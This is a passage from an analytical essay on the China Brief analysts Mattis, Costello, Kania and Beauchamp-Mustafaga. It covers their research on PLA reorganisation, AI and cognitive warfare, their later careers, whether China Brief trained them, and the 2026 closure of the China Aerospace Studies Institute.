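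Costello also revised smaller points. In 2024 he placed mapping and navigation in the Aerospace Force, but in 2025 he moved them to the Information Support Force. He described the "Information Technology Force" in 2024 as apparently a communications branch, and in 2025 as an alias of the Cyberspace Operations Base. The cyber article also gives the old number of one air force unit as 95830 in the text and 95380 in a table. Such small slips matter here because this method depends on matching names and numbers. The overall structure is much more reliable than any single identification. *PLA Aerospace Power*, a guide from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, also describes four services and four supporting arms.

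Wuthnow adds that the commander of the Eastern Theatre, who would lead a war over Taiwan, does not command the space, cyber or information forces. The Central Military Commission and its Joint Staff Department must decide how much of each to assign him and how much to keep for other emergencies. AI tools in his headquarters would therefore depend on data and networks that others control.

### From information to decisions

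Mattis's December 2016 article discussed how intelligence officers select what a commander needs from large amounts of collected data. It was the first of two parts on modernising military intelligence. Jamestown lists the second under Kania, so the first is the safer guide to Mattis's own views.

Costello and McReynolds found a related division in the PLA's organisation. The PLA has separate terms for intelligence that supports a commander's decisions and for "technical reconnaissance", the collection of signals and images that directly supports operations. The reforms put the central intelligence analysts in the Joint Staff Department and most of the national collectors in the Strategic Support Force. This made Mattis's problem of selection harder. If collectors use AI to filter what their satellites record, the program may discard data that an analyst elsewhere would have wanted.

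By 2024 some officers hoped that better networks would solve the problem. Wuthnow cites a PLA senior colonel who wrote that commanders in past wars had spent 85 percent of their time processing information and 15 percent thinking about operations. The colonel claimed that integrated networks would reverse the proportions. The exact reversal makes the figures look more like an illustration than a measurement. The colonel also had more faith in technology than the textbook writers Mattis had read. Wuthnow thinks it logical that the Information Support Force would add AI tools to help commanders, but this is his inference, and he describes no such tool in use.

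### Cognitive domain operations

Costello had the most trouble placing the 311 Base, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan. In 2016 he found personnel links between it and the Strategic Support Force, but two years later he and McReynolds still could not say where in the force it belonged. In their 2024 article they called it an outlier. By 2025 Costello had found that the Cyberspace Operations Base was responsible for psychological warfare as well as hacking and jamming. The people who steal information about an opponent may therefore now share a headquarters with those who try to influence that opponent.

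In a China Brief article of September 2019, Beauchamp-Mustafaga examined the PLA's hopes for cognitive domain operations, its concept for using information to influence how an opponent's public and commanders think and decide. He presented them as the next stage of psychological warfare, covering public opinion in peacetime as well as decisions in war. Chinese military researchers were interested in AI tools such as deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings of real people, and automated analysis of opinion on social media.

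In a 2023 report for RAND on "next-generation" psychological warfare, he surveyed Chinese interest in advanced computing and brain science, along with older ideas such as sonic weapons. That year he and several RAND colleagues also wrote about generative AI. They argued that it could make fake social media accounts cheaper to run and harder to recognise, because it can write fluently in a language the operator barely knows. In testimony to the congressional commission in February 2024, he applied this argument to the Chinese military.

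The mechanism is plausible, and the Chinese publications are good evidence that military researchers wanted such tools, but much weaker evidence that PLA units were using them. A fake account with an AI-made picture does not show whether soldiers, police or a contractor created it. PLA writings also cannot show whether such accounts change anyone's mind.

### When the sources close

Morris (2026) argues in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* that all this work is hampered because outsiders have access to fewer and fewer authoritative PLA texts, and the reforms have made many of the remaining ones outdated. Recent PLA newspapers and journals contain few specifics about using AI and other new weapons in war, or obscure them with political jargon. Analysts therefore infer current strategy from old books, and Morris warns that less capable analysts may assume the PLA thinks as Americans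 do. He wants the US government to resume publishing translations of foreign military texts.

The Chinese government has also tightened access to news and online notices. On 8 February 2025 its internet regulator issued rules on online military information. Morris, citing CNN, reports that the rules prohibit sharing undisclosed details of weapons tests and exercises, and of the structure, tasks and capabilities of military units.

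Morris's objection most weakens claims about how the PLA would fight. Costello and McReynolds relied heavily on two 2013 books, a PLA strategy text and a collection of lectures by PLA general Ye Zheng, to describe the Strategic Support Force's role in war. Both books predate the force, which no longer exists. Mattis's account of the textbooks remains good evidence of what the PLA taught before 2016, but not of what it teaches officers about AI now. The objection weakens Beauchamp-Mustafaga's work on cognitive domain operations less if readers treat it as a record of what researchers proposed rather than as doctrine.

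Costello's map of the units is the least affected, because it never depended much on doctrine. But the new rules still threaten it, since they cover the kind of detail he collected. His Cyberspace Force article came out two months after the rules, but most of the dated notices it cites are from 2017 to 2024, so it shows how much the PLA had already let slip and gives little idea of how much an analyst starting today could find.

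## Where the four went, and whether China Brief trained them

Two of the four went into government, and the other two stayed mostly in research. Several of their biographies are undated or old, so the last column of the table gives each analyst's most recent position supported by reasonable evidence, and the date of that evidence.

| | Earlier work | Role at China Brief | Later posts | Latest confirmed position |
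|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Mattis | National Bureau of Asian Research; Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Editor, 2011–2013; contributor | Jamestown fellow; Congressional-Executive Commission on China; Special Competitive Studies Project; House Select Committee on China | President of Jamestown (October 2026) |
| John Costello | US Navy, at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Contributor | Department of Homeland Security; Cyberspace Solarium Commission; Commerce Department; Office of the National Cyber Director | Principal at WestExec Advisors (about 2025) |
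| Elsa Kania | Internships and junior analyst jobs | Contributor | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET); several fellowships; Harvard doctorate | Adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (about autumn 2025) |
| Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga | Short periods at research institutes and a congressional commission | Editor, 2014–2015; contributor | RAND | Policy researcher at RAND (February 2024) |

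### Mattis and Costello in government

Mattis gave up the editorship in 2013 but stayed at Jamestown as a fellow until 2018. In those years he wrote a guide to research on the PLA and co-wrote a book on Chinese espionage, according to the Jamestown Foundation. In May 2019 he was a research fellow at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, and later that year he became staff director of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China. This commission of legislators and executive-branch officials monitors human rights and the rule of law in China. It can hold hearings and recommend laws but not pass them.

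Jamestown describes Mattis as "part of the legislative team" behind four laws. The Hong Kong Human Rights and Democracy Act requires a yearly review of whether Hong Kong is autonomous enough for special treatment under US law. The Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act provides for sanctions on officials responsible for abuses in Xinjiang, and the Tibetan Policy and Support Act does the same for officials who interfere in the choice of the next Dalai Lama. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act bars imports from Xinjiang unless the importer can show that they were made without forced labor.

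The forced labour law doesn't fit his dates very well. A later U.S. Congress witness biography lists him as staff director only for the 116th Congress, which ended in January 2021, and the law passed in December 2021. He may have worked on an earlier version, which the House approved in 2020. "Part of the team" is still a fair description, because members of Congress introduced and voted on the bills, many other staff worked on them, and the public record does not show how much any one staff director contributed.

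None of the four laws is about the Chinese military or AI. Mattis worked closer to technology policy as director for intelligence at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit focused on AI and competition with China. The project lent him to the House Select Committee on China, and from there he returned to Jamestown as president in autumn 2023.

Costello's jobs were closer to the subject of his articles. In 2016, the year China Brief published his first studies of the Strategic Support Force, he was also a fellow on the staff of the House Oversight Committee. CNAS credits him with helping to investigate the 2015 breach at the Office of Personnel Management, in which hackers stole the files of millions of federal employees. He then directed strategy, policy and plans at the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency.

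His next post was at the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to work out a national strategy for cyberspace. The Jamestown Foundation gives his title there as deputy executive director. CNAS and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, call him a senior director and the lead of Task Force Two, which worked on cybersecurity, resilience and supply chains. Their title is probably the better one for most of his time there, because their biographies name the task force he led and seem to be older than Jamestown's, since neither mentions the Office of the National Cyber Director. But both may be copies of a single text that Costello supplied. He could also have been promoted later, so both titles may be correct.

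At the Commerce Department, Costello was deputy assistant secretary for intelligence and security. According to CNAS, he set up the department's intelligence analysis and led its analytical and regulatory work on supply chains for information and communications technology. This work addressed the risk that equipment or software from a hostile country could give that country's government a way into American networks. An executive order of May 2019 had given the department power to block such purchases. The department may have wanted Costello partly because finding out whether a supplier answers to the Chinese military takes much the same patience as tracing a PLA unit through its addresses and cover numbers, but this is a guess. The word "led" describes his position rather than a result, since any rule the department issued was the work of many officials and lawyers.

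Costello was later chief of staff at the Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House. An undated Jamestown page lists him as a principal at WestExec Advisors, a Washington consultancy. The page also includes his 2025 articles, but the article list may update automatically while the biography stays the same, so the page supports dating the WestExec job to "about 2025" at best.

### Kania and Beauchamp-Mustafaga in research

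Kania has mostly held adjunct and non-resident fellowships, which are usually part-time. *Elsa B. Kania*, an early biography from The Strategy Bridge, places her at CNAS, the publisher of *Battlefield Singularity*, and lists AI among her main subjects. She was also a research fellow at CSET, where she worked on Chinese military innovation. She and two colleagues, Helen Toner and Jeff Ding, testified about AI competition to the congressional commission on US-China security. In an article listed by CSET, she and Andrew Imbrie argued that the United States should not neglect the security and reliability of AI as it turned to strategic competition. Her 2017 report, by contrast, had focused mainly on the race to overtake.

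It is less clear whether she is still at CNAS. The Women's Media Center, which keeps a directory of experts for journalists, lists CNAS as a past position and gives her current post as visiting scholar at the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii. CNAS's *Elsa B. Kania* lists CNAS as her current position and the Asia-Pacific Center as a previous one. CNAS should know who its own fellows are, and its page is also more recent, because it describes her as receiving her Harvard doctorate "as of fall 2025" while the Women's Media Center still calls her a doctoral candidate. She may have left CNAS and come back.

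An older biography from the Korea Economic Institute lists Beauchamp-Mustafaga as an associate policy researcher at RAND and a professor at its graduate school. By February 2024, when he testified on cognitive domain operations, he was a policy researcher. He may well have changed jobs in the nearly three years since.

Neither has held a senior government post, so evidence of their influence on policy has to come from their testimony and publications. Kania also testified to the House intelligence committee in July 2018 about Chinese threats to American research. Legislators invite witnesses they think are worth hearing, but an invitation is poor evidence that they followed the witness's advice.

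### The case for calling it training

The clearest statement that China Brief trained its analysts comes from Jamestown itself. When the Jamestown Foundation (2023) announced Mattis's appointment as president, its chairman, Willem de Vogel, said that Mattis had "trained for two years" as editor under Glen Howard, the outgoing president. Jamestown had an incentive to present its new president as its own product. De Vogel was also explaining why Mattis was ready to run Jamestown, and running a periodical under the previous president is good preparation for that. His remark doesn't show that China Brief taught Mattis, let alone its outside contributors, to analyse China.

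The publications are better evidence. Costello's two 2016 articles on the Strategic Support Force led to the much longer 2018 study. Kania reused her drone article in *Battlefield Singularity*, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga's 2019 article on cognitive domain operations came before his RAND report and his testimony on related subjects. A short article lets an analyst test an idea in public and see who disagrees, and Costello corrected himself within the year. Editing also makes an author revise, and an editor who handles some 25 issues a year must learn a lot about which sources to trust.

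But a sequence of publications does not prove that China Brief trained the analysts. Beauchamp-Mustafaga published his 2019 article four years after he stopped editing China Brief, so by then he was no longer learning the trade there. Kania's material moved both into and out of China Brief, and some of it appeared in her CNAS report long before it appeared there.

All four had also learned a good deal elsewhere. Mattis had spent four years as a CIA analyst working on counterintelligence, and before that he had done research and editing for the National Bureau of Asian Research, so he already had experience as an editor. Costello learned Chinese at the Defense Language Institute and specialised at the NSA in foreign cyber, electronic and information warfare, which are almost exactly the functions of the force he described in China Brief.

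Kania wrote a prize-winning undergraduate thesis at Harvard on how the PLA's thinking about information warfare had developed. She studied in Beijing and had early jobs at the Defense Department, the cybersecurity company FireEye and the Long Term Strategy Group, a consultancy. Beauchamp-Mustafaga lived in China for more than three years and attended seven schools there. He also spent time at two European research institutes, at Peking University and on the staff of the congressional commission to which he later testified. Their biographies do not date most of these jobs, so some may have overlapped with China Brief or come after it. Their language study and degrees are stronger evidence that they got training outside China Brief.

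Any training should also show in the analysts' work. Costello's second article on the Strategic Support Force rests on much better evidence than his first, but ten more months of notices and newspaper reports had become available by then. Kania's articles show less sign of training, since the editors let through comparisons with the United States that lacked American figures in both 2017 and 2019.

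Intelligence agencies keep most of their analysts' work secret, so someone who leaves has little to show a new employer. China Brief may have helped Costello and Mattis by giving them signed articles in a periodical that officials read, rather than by teaching them skills. This seems to me the most plausible benefit for those two, though nobody has asked the people who hired them.

### A comparison that could settle it

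This account includes these four because they became known, so their careers are poor evidence of whether China Brief leads to such work. Suppose 300 people wrote for it in the 2010s. It would look like a good route if 100 of them went on to similar posts and a bad one if only these four did, and their careers are compatible with either figure. Even a small test would also have to follow David Cohen and Peter Wood, who edited China Brief in the same decade as Mattis and Beauchamp-Mustafaga.

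A better study would begin with everyone who published in China Brief in a fixed period, say 2011 to 2016. The researcher would record each author's background before their first article, including degrees, languages and government jobs, and where they worked five and ten years later. The researcher would also need to define success in advance and trace the people who left the field, who are less likely to have a biography on a think tank's website.

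This would give a rate, but a high rate could mean only that the editors were good at picking promising people. The study would therefore need a comparison group with similar backgrounds who did not write for China Brief, ideally people whose pitches the editors nearly accepted. If the published authors did clearly better than this group, China Brief probably helped. To tell whether the help came from the editing or the byline, the researcher could compare first drafts with final versions and see whether an author's later first drafts needed fewer corrections. Only Jamestown is likely to have those records.

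### The closing of the China Aerospace Studies Institute

This kind of work also had support outside China Brief. Kania was also an associate of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of Air University, which educates Air Force officers. The institute translates and studies public Chinese military sources, and is now losing all its civilian staff.

Early in the year, the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *CASI Quarterly update #1 for 2026* (2026) began its entry on personnel with "Things are up in the air right now." On 22 September the institute announced on its website that Air University had decided to close it. The notice is no longer on the site, but 山猫 (2026) summarised it in *经费停拨，美军对华智库CASI将正式关闭* for the Chinese news site Guancha. All posts would lose their funding on 1 October. The institute would try to keep paying its staff and meeting its commitments until March 2027, after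 which the researchers would have to find other work. It also cancelled the tenth-anniversary celebration it had planned for February.

The Air Force disputes that this is a closure. Scanlon (2026), in *Air Force, civilian staff dispute status of China Aerospace Studies Institute*, reported that the director, Brendan Mulvaney, expected the move to effectively end the institute, while the service said its mission would continue. Mattis and Christopher Nye, a Jamestown fellow, replied in October in *China is Watching Us. Is the U.S. Air Force Still Watching China?* (2026). They quote the Air Force's position that "assigned military service members" will carry on the work, but found that the military posts were two held by master sergeants and a deputy's job that had been vacant for more than a year. Mulvaney told them or other reporters that civilians had always done all the research.

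Given those numbers, the Air Force's statement is hard to believe as far as research is concerned. The mission could formally continue, and two sergeants could keep the website running and send out existing reports, but they could hardly replace ten civilian specialists. Mulvaney has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Air Force could easily correct his staffing figures if they were wrong. He also said the cut had nothing to do with the quality or purpose of the institute's work. Air University's main task is teaching, and the institute has no degree students of its own.

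Mattis and Nye mainly argue that other organisations could not replace the institute. RAND, university centres and Jamestown publish a lot of open-source research on China, but Mattis and Nye say they do not translate PLA doctrine on the same scale or teach military units across the force, and that they lack the trust and access of a body inside the Air Force. The institute translated both the 2013 and 2020 editions of the PLA's *Science of Military Strategy*, and in March 2026 it added a book on missile campaigns. Such translations take a long time and bring little credit, but many other analysts depend on them.

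Their strongest point is about translation, because anyone can check what the other organisations have published. Access and trust are harder to judge from outside. Mattis and Nye also give figures for the institute's reach in 2025, including nearly 80,000 website visitors and more than 50,000 downloaded reports. These figures measure demand, not whether commanders made better decisions. Mattis is Jamestown's president, so his refusal to offer it as a substitute makes the argument more credible. But the institute also sponsored outside researchers, so people in his field stand to lose funding as well as translations.

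Morris called for a revival of public translation, perhaps at the Library of Congress. Less than three months later, Air University decided to give up one of the few government programmes already doing this work.

The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Khanna Seek Answers on Air Force Changes* (2026), published on 4 November, reports that the committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat asked the Air Force secretary for a briefing. They warned that the service might end up paying outside contractors more for the same expertise. Mattis was once on loan to the committee, but nothing public connects his article with its letter. Scanlon's *Lawmakers press Air Force on civilian cuts at China aerospace institute* (2026) covered the request two days later. A briefing would not restore the posts, and under the institute's timetable the staff have until March.
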